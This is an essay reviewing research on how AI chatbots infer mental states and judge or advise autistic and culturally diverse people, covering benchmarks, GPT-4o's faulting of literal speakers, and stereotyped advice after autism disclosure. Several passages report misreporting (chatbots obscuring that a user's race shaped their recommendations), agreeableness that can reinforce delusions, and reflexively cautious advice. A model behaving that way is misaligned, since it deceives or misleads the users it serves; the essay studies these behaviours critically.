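The two newer models did almost as well without pictures of the people whose minds they were supposed to read. In one question, the model has to choose whether a group of children are feeling disappointment, nervousness, confusion or happiness. All three models chose happiness without the picture, while people said they couldn't answer without it.

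Al Nazi and colleagues attribute much of this to models' preference for positive answers. To avoid stereotypes, their annotators removed material that showed people in an undignified light, so the right answers mostly describe people who are calm, capable or getting on well. A model that assumes people are content will therefore do well on this benchmark, but it will do badly with a user who isn't. Training on human ratings pushes models towards pleasant answers. This explanation comes from looking at individual answers, and nobody has measured how much of the score it accounts for. GPT-4.1 may also have worded the right answers in a way that other models can recognize.

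The people in the photographs had no say in the answers. Native speakers and cultural experts had written earlier questions about some of these images, but those were mostly about food, clothing and rituals. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions about mental states, and two annotators can't belong to all the cultures shown. If a question asks what a guest at a Nigerian ceremony is feeling, a model gets the point for agreeing with GPT-4.1 and the annotators, even if the guest would have said something else. The human score of 98% measures how often the raters agreed with the answer key, and they could agree with it and still be wrong about the guest. Al Nazi and colleagues themselves warn against treating a high score as proof of cultural competence.

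InternVL-3.5 dropped to between 70% and 75% on images from Argentina and Russia, while all the models did well on images from Colombia and France. But this comparison uses only 83 photographs from a collection that covers 30 countries, so one or two unusual pictures could change a country's score.

### The same stories in other languages

Other researchers have translated existing tests. For *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated 900 stories and conversations from three English benchmarks into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. GPT-4o drafted the translations, and three people for each language corrected them. The test has 15,115 questions, some about facts in the story and others about what a character believes, so researchers can tell whether a model has trouble with the language or with the mental states.

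Most of the ten models answered the factual questions well in every language and did much worse on the questions about beliefs. They also gave different answers to the same belief question in different languages. English was not always the easiest. On questions about conversations, Llama-3.3-70B scored 59% in English and 42% in Japanese, but DeepSeek R1 scored 76% in English and 84% in Chinese. GPT-4o did 11 points better in Japanese than in Chinese. A user's language can therefore affect how well a model follows what people believe, but which language works better depends on the model.

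XToM provides little information about culture, because Chan and colleagues kept the stories the same and even replaced the characters' English names with labels such as "Person 1". The Japanese version still describes people that the English-language writers imagined. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly translates two existing tests into Japanese and examines how translation errors affect the scores.

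Sadhu and colleagues tried to add the missing culture. They translated 502 questions into six languages besides English, then had Llama-3.1 and GPT-3.5 rewrite the stories with local details. In one story, Xiao Hong visits a friend instead of helping her club prepare for an event. In the Western version, she is Emily and the event is the school's Spring Fling. The six models they tested scored about the same with and without the local details. Scores were lower in Bangla, Hindi and Arabic than in English, Chinese and French. In English, the added details lowered scores slightly, perhaps because they were a distraction.

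The rewriting models had to leave the core of each story and its answer unchanged. If a friend is grateful for Xiao Hong's visit in one version, she must be equally grateful for Emily's in another, even though in a different culture she might be embarrassed that someone had let down a group for her sake. A benchmark made this way can show whether a model copes with unfamiliar names and customs, but not whether it knows that people from different cultures may feel differently about the same event, because the correct answer is the same in every version.

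### Which people a model's answers resemble

Researchers also ask models for their own answers to surveys and compare these with people's. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues did this with the World Values Survey, a survey of people around the world on topics such as religion, trust, family and politics. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from a model and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model was GPT-3.5, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of this research.

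The greater a nation's cultural distance from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled its people's average answers across all the questions (r = −0.70). This comparison used an existing measure of cultural distance, which was available for 49 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

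This correlation comes from survey answers about values, and the model wasn't trying to infer what anyone else thought, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that models understand WEIRD people better. In another experiment, which is closer to mentalizing, the researchers asked the model how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do. People elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles. The model's idea of an average person was therefore WEIRD, although most people are not. An assistant that knows nothing about a user might start from a similar idea.

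Later work has found the same bias in newer models. In *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), models invented people to match answers to a personality questionnaire, and these people were too often young, educated, white, heterosexual and Western. When the researchers raised the scores for psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and impulsiveness, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. This association is worrying in a system that has to guess what its users are like.

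Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten survey questions to twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese models. They placed the answers on a map of the world's cultures, with one axis running from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten were in the self-expression half, where Western countries tend to be. But changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model as far as the distance between some countries.

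To measure this instability, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between rewordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that chance and wording affect the answers more than the choice of model does. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations (42%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable for 25 of 29 rewordings of the question. These results are a good reason to doubt claims that one model is more Western than another. They don't cast the same doubt on the bias that all the models share, because the ratio counts only differences between models as signal.

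Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, which may have made the models look more Western. *Measuring the Machine* describes research in Arabic and English in which models came closer to a population's answers when asked in that population's main language. Training on a different mix of texts may help too. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), the older models BLOOM and Qwen gave less WEIRD answers than GPT-4, but their answers were 2% to 4% more likely to conflict with human rights, especially on gender. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. An assistant needs to know that some users hold this view, but need not agree with them.

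### Recognizing what someone wants without acting on it

All these tests score a model on its answers. Two papers from 2026 examine the insides of models instead, and their findings make the scores harder to interpret. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studies messages in which people share something they have made. In one version, the sender is proud of a birdhouse and wants someone to appreciate it, while in the other the sender wants blunt criticism. Both versions end with the same words, so only the earlier text shows what the sender wants.

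Kwon trained a simple classifier to identify which of the two wishes the sender had, using the numbers inside the model just before it replied. The classifier was right every time in all six models tested, even with phrasings that were not in its training data. A similar classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. Kwon then removed the explicit statement of what the sender wanted, leaving only a clue, such as that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio. The classifier was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% from the words alone.

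The models often didn't act on this information. When the sender only wanted appreciation, three of the six models withheld feedback in 57% to 65% of their replies and gave unrequested feedback in the rest. The other three withheld it in 82% to 93%. When Kwon strengthened the signal for appreciation inside the first three models, they withheld feedback in 85% to 98% of their replies. A plain instruction worked about as well. But a strong enough signal could also make a model ignore a real request for criticism.

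The six models are small ones whose internal workings are open to researchers. If the finding holds for larger assistants, some replies that look like misreadings come from a tendency to offer feedback rather than a failure to recognize what the user wants. Developers could fix those replies by changing how the model responds, without teaching it anything new about people. However, Kwon's senders express pride and invite criticism in conventional ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would also recognize what someone wants when they describe a proud achievement as a flat list of facts.

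Sahin and colleagues studied how models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, solve the false-belief test. They compared the test with two tasks that have the same logic but involve no minds. One was the outdated-photograph task that psychologists had used with autistic children. The other was a few lines of computer code in which one variable either keeps an old copy of a list or reflects every change to it.

A language model contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Sahin and colleagues took the output of one head while the model was reading one story, inserted it while the model was reading another, and measured how much the answer changed. They did this for every head to map which ones mattered for each task. The maps for beliefs, photographs and code were very similar, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.90. One group of heads detected that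 a record no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. A signal from the photograph task changed the model's answers about beliefs as much as a signal from the belief task did.

The same heads also handle computer code, which is evidence that the model hasn't only memorized false-belief stories. It also means a model can pass the test by tracking out-of-date information in general. People seem to differ, because a region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. But a model can detect that Sally's information is out of date without representing anything about how people like Sally think or talk.

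### Why a high score says little about a particular user

If these tests measure what an assistant needs, raising a model's score should make it more helpful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, checked this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four methods that raise scores on theory of mind benchmarks, such as telling the model to take the other person's perspective or training it on more examples. They then measured how well the models helped in simulated conversations with users.

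None of the methods significantly improved help with mathematics, physics, coding or editing. They did improve GPT-4o's emotional support, but only slightly. Training made Llama significantly worse on some measures, including ethical conduct. Gong and colleagues also had 100 people talk with the models about problems such as a crisis at work, and concluded that the gains were often too small for users to notice. The experiment tested only these methods on two older models, so better benchmark scores might still accompany better help in other cases, but developers can't assume that they will.

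The gap probably has several causes. A benchmark question makes clear that someone's mental state matters and lists a few possibilities. A user who types "Fix this" does neither, and the blocks task suggests that models can fail to consider another person's view unless prompted to. A benchmark also has one answer for everyone, and its average score can hide poor results for a small group, as in the invented population.

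A better test of how well a model reads a group would take its correct answers from members of that group. None of the benchmarks described here does this for autistic people. The work by Zhang and colleagues includes autistic adults only as an average score for comparison, and nobody asked them what they had meant or felt. The 2026 preprint on double empathy offers a way to do it. Autistic and non-autistic storytellers rated their own emotions, and a model could read or watch the same stories and try to predict those ratings. Researchers would have to allow for storytellers who find their own feelings hard to identify, and ask permission to use such personal recordings. They could then compare the model's errors for the two groups directly.

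## How ChatGPT judges a direct or literal speaker

People paste messages from partners and colleagues into ChatGPT and ask what the other person meant, or who is in the wrong. The person being judged isn't in the conversation to correct a mistake, and may never hear about it. If the model treats an unusual way of speaking as a fault, it could judge an autistic person more harshly, even if nobody has mentioned autism.

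Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested how GPT-4o, which many people were then using through ChatGPT, judges a direct or literal speaker in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*. They had GPT-4o write 300 two-message exchanges, using prompts adapted from *NeuroBridge* (2025), an earlier tool that trains non-autistic people to communicate with autistic people. An autistic co-author and two autistic advisers then revised the exchanges to make them more realistic. The second speaker is always direct or literal, as many autistic people are.

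A hundred of the exchanges involve a hint. In one, a speaker asks, "Did you check if there are any tickets left?", perhaps wanting to know how many there are, and the other replies, "Yes, I checked." Another hundred involve a figure of speech that the second speaker seems to take literally. In the last hundred, the second speaker is blunt. For example, when someone mentions taking up photography, the other replies, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up."

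The researchers then asked GPT-4o to act as a "communication expert" and say which speaker needed to improve their communication. It could choose the first speaker, the second, both or neither, and had to explain its choice. It judged every exchange under four conditions: with nothing added to the question, with the information that one of the speakers was autistic, with an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance" (one that treats neurotypes as different rather than defective), and with both additions. The table shows how often GPT-4o said that only the direct speaker needed to improve.

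| Added to the question | Hints | Figures of speech | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Take a neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both additions | 12% | 1% | 53% |

With nothing added, GPT-4o faulted the direct speaker in 222 of the 300 exchanges. With both additions, it faulted the speaker in 66, 53 of which involved blunt replies. Mentioning autism alone made no statistically significant difference to its verdicts on bluntness.

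GPT-4o almost never blamed the first speaker, and it chose "both" almost as rarely. As the question included more context, it moved from blaming the direct speaker to blaming nobody. On the double empathy view, "both" would often be a natural answer. The person who wanted to know about the tickets, for example, could have asked how many were left, but GPT-4o hardly ever suggested changes of this kind.

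### One exchange, read two ways

In one exchange, the first speaker says, "His words cut like a knife," and the second asks, "Is anyone bleeding?" The question is a joke about someone else's pain if the second speaker knows that the man said something hurtful, but it shows urgent concern if they think he has physically injured someone.

GPT-4o sometimes described literal replies to figures of speech as misunderstandings. At other times it assumed they were deliberate, calling them "purposeful deflection", "intentionally joking" or "sarcastic". This assumption could also lead it to judge the speaker favourably. When one speaker said that a woman had a sharp tongue, the other asked whether she should be careful not to cut herself. GPT-4o called this "witty" and said that nobody needed to improve. If the question was sincere, this reading was as wrong as calling it sarcastic.

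GPT-4o faulted some people even though it had recognized that they misunderstood, and it may have misread some of the people it excused. The 76% in the table is therefore not the rate at which it misread literal speakers.

People also tend to assume that an odd reply is deliberate. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025), 59 Mandarin speakers read exchanges such as one in which someone says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Participants who thought a person had written the replies chose irony as the explanation 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times. For those who thought an AI had written them, the counts were 634 and 455. The researchers had written the replies to be ironic, so irony was usually the right answer. But the experiment shows how much readers' interpretation of the same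 words depends on who they think wrote them.

*Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens* (Walsh, Linehan and Ryan, 2025) reports on focus groups with 18 autistic young adults. Several worried about seeming rude, and one said that neurotypical people "tend to seek out hidden meanings in our words".

As in the blunt-message model, sarcasm may be the best guess when a stranger asks "Is anyone bleeding?" but still be wrong for the few people who mean the question literally. In a real conversation, the first speaker could clear this up by replying, "No, he just upset me," but these exchanges stop after two messages.

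### Understanding the literal speaker and still finding fault

When the question mentioned autism, GPT-4o often inferred that the second speaker was probably the autistic one. It then described the literal reply as a sign of "difficulty in understanding figurative language" and recommended that this person improve. It did not suggest that the first speaker use plainer language. GPT-4o had apparently identified what went wrong in these cases, so better mentalizing would not have changed its verdict, which depended on a view about who should adapt to whom.

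Other GPT-4o responses described the first speaker as possibly autistic and therefore needing more detail or gentler wording. This is possible, since the question did not identify the autistic speaker, but the direct speaker again had to change.

GPT-4o called literal answers to hints "vague", and called them "unhelpful" even when they were "technically correct". The criticism is partly fair, because someone who hears "Yes, I checked" still doesn't know whether there are any tickets. But the question was vague too, and GPT-4o blamed it in only two cases.

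With both additions, GPT-4o described directness as a "different, yet valid, way of communicating". This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because asking for a neurodiversity-informed stance comes close to telling the model which answer the researchers want. The experiment also had no comparison set of plainly cruel replies, so it can't show whether the added context made GPT-4o better at understanding literal speakers or just more reluctant to criticize anyone.

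Bluntness is harder to judge than literalness. GPT-4o accepted a flat refusal of a beach trip but objected when someone told a person hoping to learn chess that most people lose interest fast. The distinction seems sensible, because the first reply only states the speaker's own taste, while the second discourages someone else. The remark about the painting phase could hurt whoever wrote it. Knowing that the writer is autistic may make malice less likely, but it doesn't make the message kinder. The 53% that remained is therefore weak evidence of bias. The results for hints and figures of speech are stronger evidence, because a literal reply usually does little harm.

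### What the exchanges can't show

The direct speaker always spoke second, so GPT-4o may have faulted whoever replied. Researchers could check this with exchanges where the direct speaker goes first and the other person replies with a hint. GPT-4o also wrote the first drafts of the exchanges, from prompts that asked for a mismatch, and the second message was always the odd one. A model that has to look for a communication problem will probably pick the odd message.

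Haroon and colleagues did not put the same question to people for comparison. The autistic advisers revised the exchanges, but the paper does not report whom they would have faulted. Non-autistic observers tend to rate autistic speakers less favourably, so they might have blamed the direct speaker as often as GPT-4o did. In that case GPT-4o would still be biased, but in a way that is common among people.

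Missing a hint may also be a poor marker of autism. In *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024) tested 26 autistic and 26 neurotypical students with short stories that ended in an ambiguous remark. In one, a friend in a car says, "I'm cold." If the friend doesn't know that the heater is broken, this is probably a request to turn it on. If the friend does know, it is only a comment. Students chose between two paraphrases, one for each meaning.

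When the story implied a request, autistic students answered correctly 86.5% of the time and neurotypical students 82.7%. When it implied a comment, the figures were 85.6% and 89.4%. The two groups did not differ significantly. Over half of the autistic students had diagnosed themselves, and choosing between two written meanings is easier than noticing a hint unprompted. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the speaker in the ticket exchange as a typical autistic adult. The experiment by Haroon and colleagues shows how GPT-4o judged literal speakers, but it did not measure how often autistic people speak that way, so it cannot show how many of them GPT-4o would judge like this.

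### Fifty couples' quarrels

In a second phase, Haroon and colleagues looked at what GPT-4o associates with autism when it writes the dialogue itself. They gave it 50 sources of conflict between married partners, such as one partner refusing to do agreed chores. For each, GPT-4o wrote a conversation of up to six messages in which one partner was clearly at fault. In a separate request, they asked it to choose one partner to be autistic, rewrite the conversation to fit, and explain its choice.

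GPT-4o often portrayed the autistic partner as misreading the other's feelings and struggling to express their own. It described one autistic partner's approach to problems as "rigid and self-reliant", but presented non-autistic partners as flexible and open to help such as therapy. It attributed one partner's failure to say thank you to an "innate difficulty in remembering to verbalize gratitude". In another quarrel, it suggested that the autistic partner had broken a laptop because of overwhelming feelings. It sometimes praised autistic partners as logical and practical, but tended to add that they paid too little attention to emotion.

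These are recognizable stereotypes, but the instructions encouraged them. GPT-4o had to start with one partner at fault, make one partner autistic and then explain how the two communicated differently. Haroon and colleagues say that it often blamed the autistic partner, but they don't report how often it gave the autistic role to the partner who was already at fault. If it had chosen at random, it would have done so in about 25 of the 50 conversations. They also didn't ask it to rewrite the quarrels with, for example, a shy partner instead of an autistic one. The second phase shows which ideas about autism GPT-4o can produce, but is weaker evidence of how it would judge a real couple.

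### Four simulated students

The label "autistic" can also affect how a model describes an ordinary conversation. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to play four students with an afternoon to finish a group assignment. The simulation ran 120 times. Each student was the autistic one in 30 runs, and the other three knew it. After each conversation, the software prompted the two characters involved to say how it had gone.

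Non-autistic characters reported difficulties after 58% of conversations with the autistic character and 43% of conversations with each other. Each of the four characters took a turn as the autistic one, so their other traits can't easily explain the gap. This is good evidence that the label changed what GPT-4o-mini wrote.

Other questions were directly about neurotype. In 77% of cases, the non-autistic character said they had treated the autistic character differently. Non-autistic characters reported difficulties caused by the other character's autism in 35% of cases, while autistic characters reported difficulties caused by the other character not being autistic in 76%. These figures are harder to interpret because the questions were leading. For example, the autistic character was asked whether they had had any difficulties because the other character was not autistic.

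The gap between 35% and 76% may not reflect a stereotype either, because autistic people in the Edinburgh experiments also seemed to find mixed conversations harder than their non-autistic partners did. ChatGPT's written explanations are stronger evidence of a stereotype. In them, it described support from non-autistic characters as "often necessary", and autistic characters as overwhelmed without it and grateful when they got it. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent.

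The models in the two studies differed on who should adapt. In GPT-4o's responses, the direct speaker should change, while in GPT-4o-mini's, the non-autistic characters should be patient and helpful. But both models usually treated the autistic or direct person as the source of the difficulty, as the deficit account does.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on newer models. The closest study, *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026), tested the advice that a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to users, rather than their judgements of speakers. Other AI models graded each answer from 0 to 4 on how far it encouraged the user to act neurotypical. Adding a user profile that named their neurotype hardly changed the average score, from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT-5 and from 0.56 to 0.58 for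 Claude. Explicit instructions not to recommend masking, along with other guidance, lowered the averages to 0.50 and 0.31. As with GPT-4o, an instruction about how to respond had more effect than information about neurotype.

Stereotypes about autistic style may also differ between models. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, had seven fairly small models rewrite sentences from Reddit, once as an autistic person and once as a neurotypical person. The autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording (a difference of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), and both versions preserved the meaning equally well. Some models failed at the task altogether, including one that often returned only the words "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version. These results don't show that the models share a consistent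 picture of how autistic people write.

Newer models are often very good at recognizing hints. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on implied meaning in English and Chinese. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the intended meaning for 97% of the English questions about indirect speech. But the models did worse on longer dialogues from television comedies, where their mistakes were more often literal readings than people's were.

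A model that is good at finding hidden meanings should help users who hint, but not necessarily those who mean exactly what they say. It might even be quicker to fault someone who misses a hint. Haroon and colleagues have released their exchanges and prompts, so researchers could test this on current models and ask autistic and non-autistic people to judge the same exchanges.

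## What chatbots advise after a user says they are autistic

People who tell a chatbot they are autistic when asking for advice usually hope for advice that suits them better, but the chatbot may give them the advice it associates with autistic people in general. This misreading starts from the word "autistic", so it can happen even when the user's message is clear.

Caleb Wohn is an autistic computer scientist at Virginia Tech. In an interview quoted in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026), he said that, growing up, he would sometimes have been tempted to seek advice from something that seemed objective and wasn't a person. He wanted to know how its answers would change if he disclosed his autism.

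### Twelve stereotypes and 1,440 dilemmas

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, creative and uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote an everyday dilemma with two reasonable answers. In the introversion dilemma, the user is drained after a long day and asks whether to join co-workers for drinks and bond with the team, or decline and rest. Six language models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 1,440.

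The same six models then answered each dilemma ten times under each of four conditions. The user either claimed the stereotypical trait (for example, by saying they were introverted), claimed the opposite trait, said only that they were autistic, or didn't describe themselves. This produced about 345,000 responses.

Researchers can use the conditions that state a trait to check whether a dilemma is sensitive to that trait. If a model gives introverts and extroverts different advice about invitations, for example, they can test whether the word "autistic" shifts the advice in the same direction as "introverted" does. Stating a trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, while disclosing autism did so in 36.

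### Staying in and sticking with favourites

Most of the models gave different advice in four kinds of dilemma when users said they were autistic. The table shows how often the six models gave the more cautious advice, averaged from the published counts.

| Advice | No mention of autism | User says they are autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% |
| Choose a familiar favourite over something new | 42% | 82% |
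| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% |
| Avoid confronting someone | 36% | 43% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its advice about invitations the most. It recommended declining 16% of the time when users didn't say they were autistic and 74% of the time when they did. In the dating dilemmas, Llama 4 Scout recommended staying home 69% of the time after disclosure, compared with 49% when nobody mentioned autism. Petrova reports only the 69% figure. Four of the six models still recommended going on the date more often than not after disclosure.

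GPT-4o-mini gave bolder advice in some situations when users said they were autistic. It advised them to push for their unusual idea in a group project 82% of the time, compared with 70% for users who gave no description of themselves. It also more often advised them to demand that a co-worker stop an annoying habit (80% against 71%). Disclosing autism made little difference to advice about telling a friend an unwelcome truth or giving up on a hard intellectual problem.

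### A label that outweighs the trait

The results for invitations are more striking when compared with the advice for people who described themselves as introverted or extroverted. The table shows how often each model recommended declining an invitation.

| Model | No description | Autistic | Introverted | Extroverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 77% | 54% | 20% |
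| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 74% | 56% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 84% | 50% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 44% | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34% | 61% | 41% | 17% |

Five of the six models treated "autistic" as a stronger reason to stay home than "introverted", although introversion is directly about how much someone enjoys company and some autistic people are extroverts. The models may also have associated autism with noise, sensory overload and burnout, which are sensible to consider before an evening in a bar. If so, they based their advice on problems that the user hadn't mentioned and might not have.

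Wohn and colleagues accept that stereotypes explain only part of their results. They include "dangerous" among the stereotypes that most models applied, because disclosing autism made those models less likely to recommend confronting someone. If the models were applying that stereotype, they should have given similar advice to users who called themselves dangerous or violent. But three of the six recommended confrontation more often to those users than to users who called themselves calm or safe. In Llama and DeepSeek, disclosing autism significantly shifted the advice in the opposite direction from describing oneself as dangerous or violent. General caution towards autistic users fits these results better than a stereotype of them as dangerous.

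It is also unclear how much of the change is specific to autism. In ordinary conversation, people mention a fact about themselves because they think it matters. If someone says "I'm autistic" and then asks whether to skip the drinks, a human friend might well hear that as a reason to skip them. The experiment had no human advisers for comparison, and no condition in which the user mentioned something unrelated, such as a hobby.

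*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested newer models on multi-step tasks, including harmless ones, and used another model to score their performance. On the harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5% with no information about the user, 50.7% with a bland description of the user's job and hobbies, and 44.6% when that description also included the sentence "I have a mental health condition." GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with scores of 62.3%, 55.7% and 51.9%. For both models, more than half of the drop came from adding the job and hobbies, so a comparison of only the first and last conditions would have wrongly attributed the whole drop to the disclosure. The effect of the disclosure itself was modest and not reliable in every model.

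The changes Wohn and colleagues found on invitations are much larger, so an irrelevant remark probably wouldn't account for most of them. Their experiment was also limited because the models had to pick one of two options, while a chatbot in normal use can suggest going for half an hour, or ask what the user finds tiring. The disclosure was a single sentence, and real users often say more about themselves. Developers have since replaced all six models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones.

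### Eleven autistic adults look at the advice

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults aged 22 to 65, whose chatbot use ranged from never to several times a day. Each participant saw three charts showing how disclosure changed the models' choices, each with a model's explanation of one of its decisions. Participants then compared three pairs of open-ended answers, with one answer in each pair written after disclosure and the other without it.

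Participants disagreed about whether the cautious advice was good. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and thought such advice could do real harm. Another thought the advice made some sense in the same kind of case. A third appreciated the caution and didn't want a chatbot to push them into something that would lead to burnout. A fourth said of the caution, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." The same person could also find the advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

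Several participants preferred the style of the answers that followed disclosure, finding them more specific and less padded. Others found them cold. One participant thought an answer treated the user as an emotionless alien, and that participant's comment was the source of the question in the paper's title.

Reading the model's explanations made people view it more favourably. One participant had assumed from a chart that the model's reasoning was condescending, then read an explanation about the autistic person's comfort and decided they had been too harsh. The explanation may have corrected a mistake. But an ordinary user sees only the explanation, and can't tell from it that the model would probably have advised someone else to go. Wohn made a similar point to Petrova: "AI is very good at seeming reliable."

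Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people. One planned to tell ChatGPT straight after the interview. Another suggested asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure, and comparing the answers. The interviews show that autistic people have no single preference for a developer to build in, but not how common each view is, because the researchers interviewed 11 people and picked the examples themselves.

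### When the average fits the group and not the person

Suppose, with invented figures, that staying home is the better choice for 60% of autistic people who ask about after-work drinks and for 40% of everyone else. An assistant that knows only whether the user is autistic, and always recommends the option more likely to be better, will tell every autistic user to stay home and everyone else to go. This turns a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups into a difference of 100 points in the advice they get.

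This assistant is right 60% of the time for both groups, which is the best it can do with the label alone, so an evaluator who compared its accuracy would find no disparity. But its wrong advice keeps autistic people at home when they would have been glad to go, and sends other people out when they needed rest. People who go out and hate it discover the mistake that evening, while people who stay home may never find out what they missed. If an autistic person asks the assistant every week, its mistakes will all push them towards seeing less of other people.

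A large change in advice doesn't prove that a model overestimates how much autistic people differ from others. If the model always picks the likelier option, a small difference between groups can cause a large change in advice. Even if the model is right about the average, its advice may be wrong for the person asking, especially if autistic people's preferences vary more than other people's, as some of the experiments on mentalizing suggest.

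An assistant should rely less on the label "autistic" when it knows more about the person. A user who says they are autistic and love parties has already told the assistant most of what it might try to guess from the label. Wohn and colleagues didn't test this, because no user in their experiment gave both a label and a trait. If the advice to such a user were as cautious as the advice to someone who said only "I'm autistic", that would be much clearer evidence of stereotyping than any of the experiment's results.

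Even full information wouldn't settle every case, because people also disagree about what good advice is. Two users might find parties equally exhausting, but one might want permission to stay home and the other encouragement to go. Eugenia Rho, who led the research group, told Petrova that "one user's bias could be another user's personalization". Ignoring the disclosure wouldn't solve this either, because people who mention their autism generally expect it to affect the advice.

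Researchers had already found the same problem with race. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) showed that chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. When users asked whether their identity had affected the recommendations, the chatbots' replies obscured that it had. A user who only hinted at their race may not have wanted the chatbot to consider it, and had no easy way to find out that it did.

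### What autistic people use ChatGPT for

Autistic people want more from a chatbot than social advice. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 3,984 Reddit, X and Tumblr posts about ChatGPT and autism, written between January 2023 and September 2025, for first-hand accounts by people who identified themselves as autistic. The largest group of benefits, 86 of the 239 coded excerpts, concerned translation between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating.

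People pasted ambiguous messages into ChatGPT to check for sarcasm or hidden meanings, and asked it to soften their own blunt drafts. One person wanted to tell a colleague that they had asked about a problem three times in a week and heard only "later". ChatGPT turned this into a calm note that said the writer's part of the system was working and asked the colleague to take the lead. Others used it to break a daunting task into steps or to cope when overwhelmed. One person typed a few words to it from a crowded public pool and said the reply helped. Several liked that they could write bluntly without causing offence, or ask for reassurance repeatedly without wearing out their families.

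Wohn and colleagues describe earlier research by JiWoong Jang and others in which autistic workers preferred a chatbot's advice on workplace communication to a person's, partly because it was structured and earnest. But professionals who reviewed the advice thought that it could be misleading and that it often assumed a neurotypical point of view.

Some posters worried about losing their own voice. One had used ChatGPT for more and more messages until they couldn't send an email without it. This person felt that colleagues were dealing with an algorithm that spoke through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". The habit was presumably hard to break because the emails worked. It may also affect colleagues. If people learn to read an unfamiliar style through practice, colleagues who receive only softened messages don't get that practice, and the autistic person has to keep doing all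 the adapting.

Ma and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT's agreeableness can reinforce delusional thinking. The evidence they quote is weak and is mostly people warning others not to rely on ChatGPT for a diagnosis. One person said they found out they were autistic through ChatGPT, and that a professional confirmed it a year later. But an assistant that tends to agree would have encouraged them just as much if they had been wrong. Other posts objected to ChatGPT for moral reasons, such as its effect on the environment and on artists' work, and at least one poster had stopped using it despite finding it useful.

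The figures are counts of excerpts, not people, so they don't show what share of autistic users benefit or have problems. Ma and colleagues couldn't confirm that any poster was autistic or that a person had written each post. People who write about ChatGPT on social media are likely to be fluent and comfortable with technology, so the posts are weak evidence about autistic people who speak or write less.

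### Profiles and memory

Many assistants now keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, or let the user write a standing profile. A single disclosure can then affect answers to later questions that don't mention autism. The best justification for the cautious advice is that someone who mentions autism while asking about a party probably thinks it is relevant. This justification doesn't apply when the information comes from a conversation last month.

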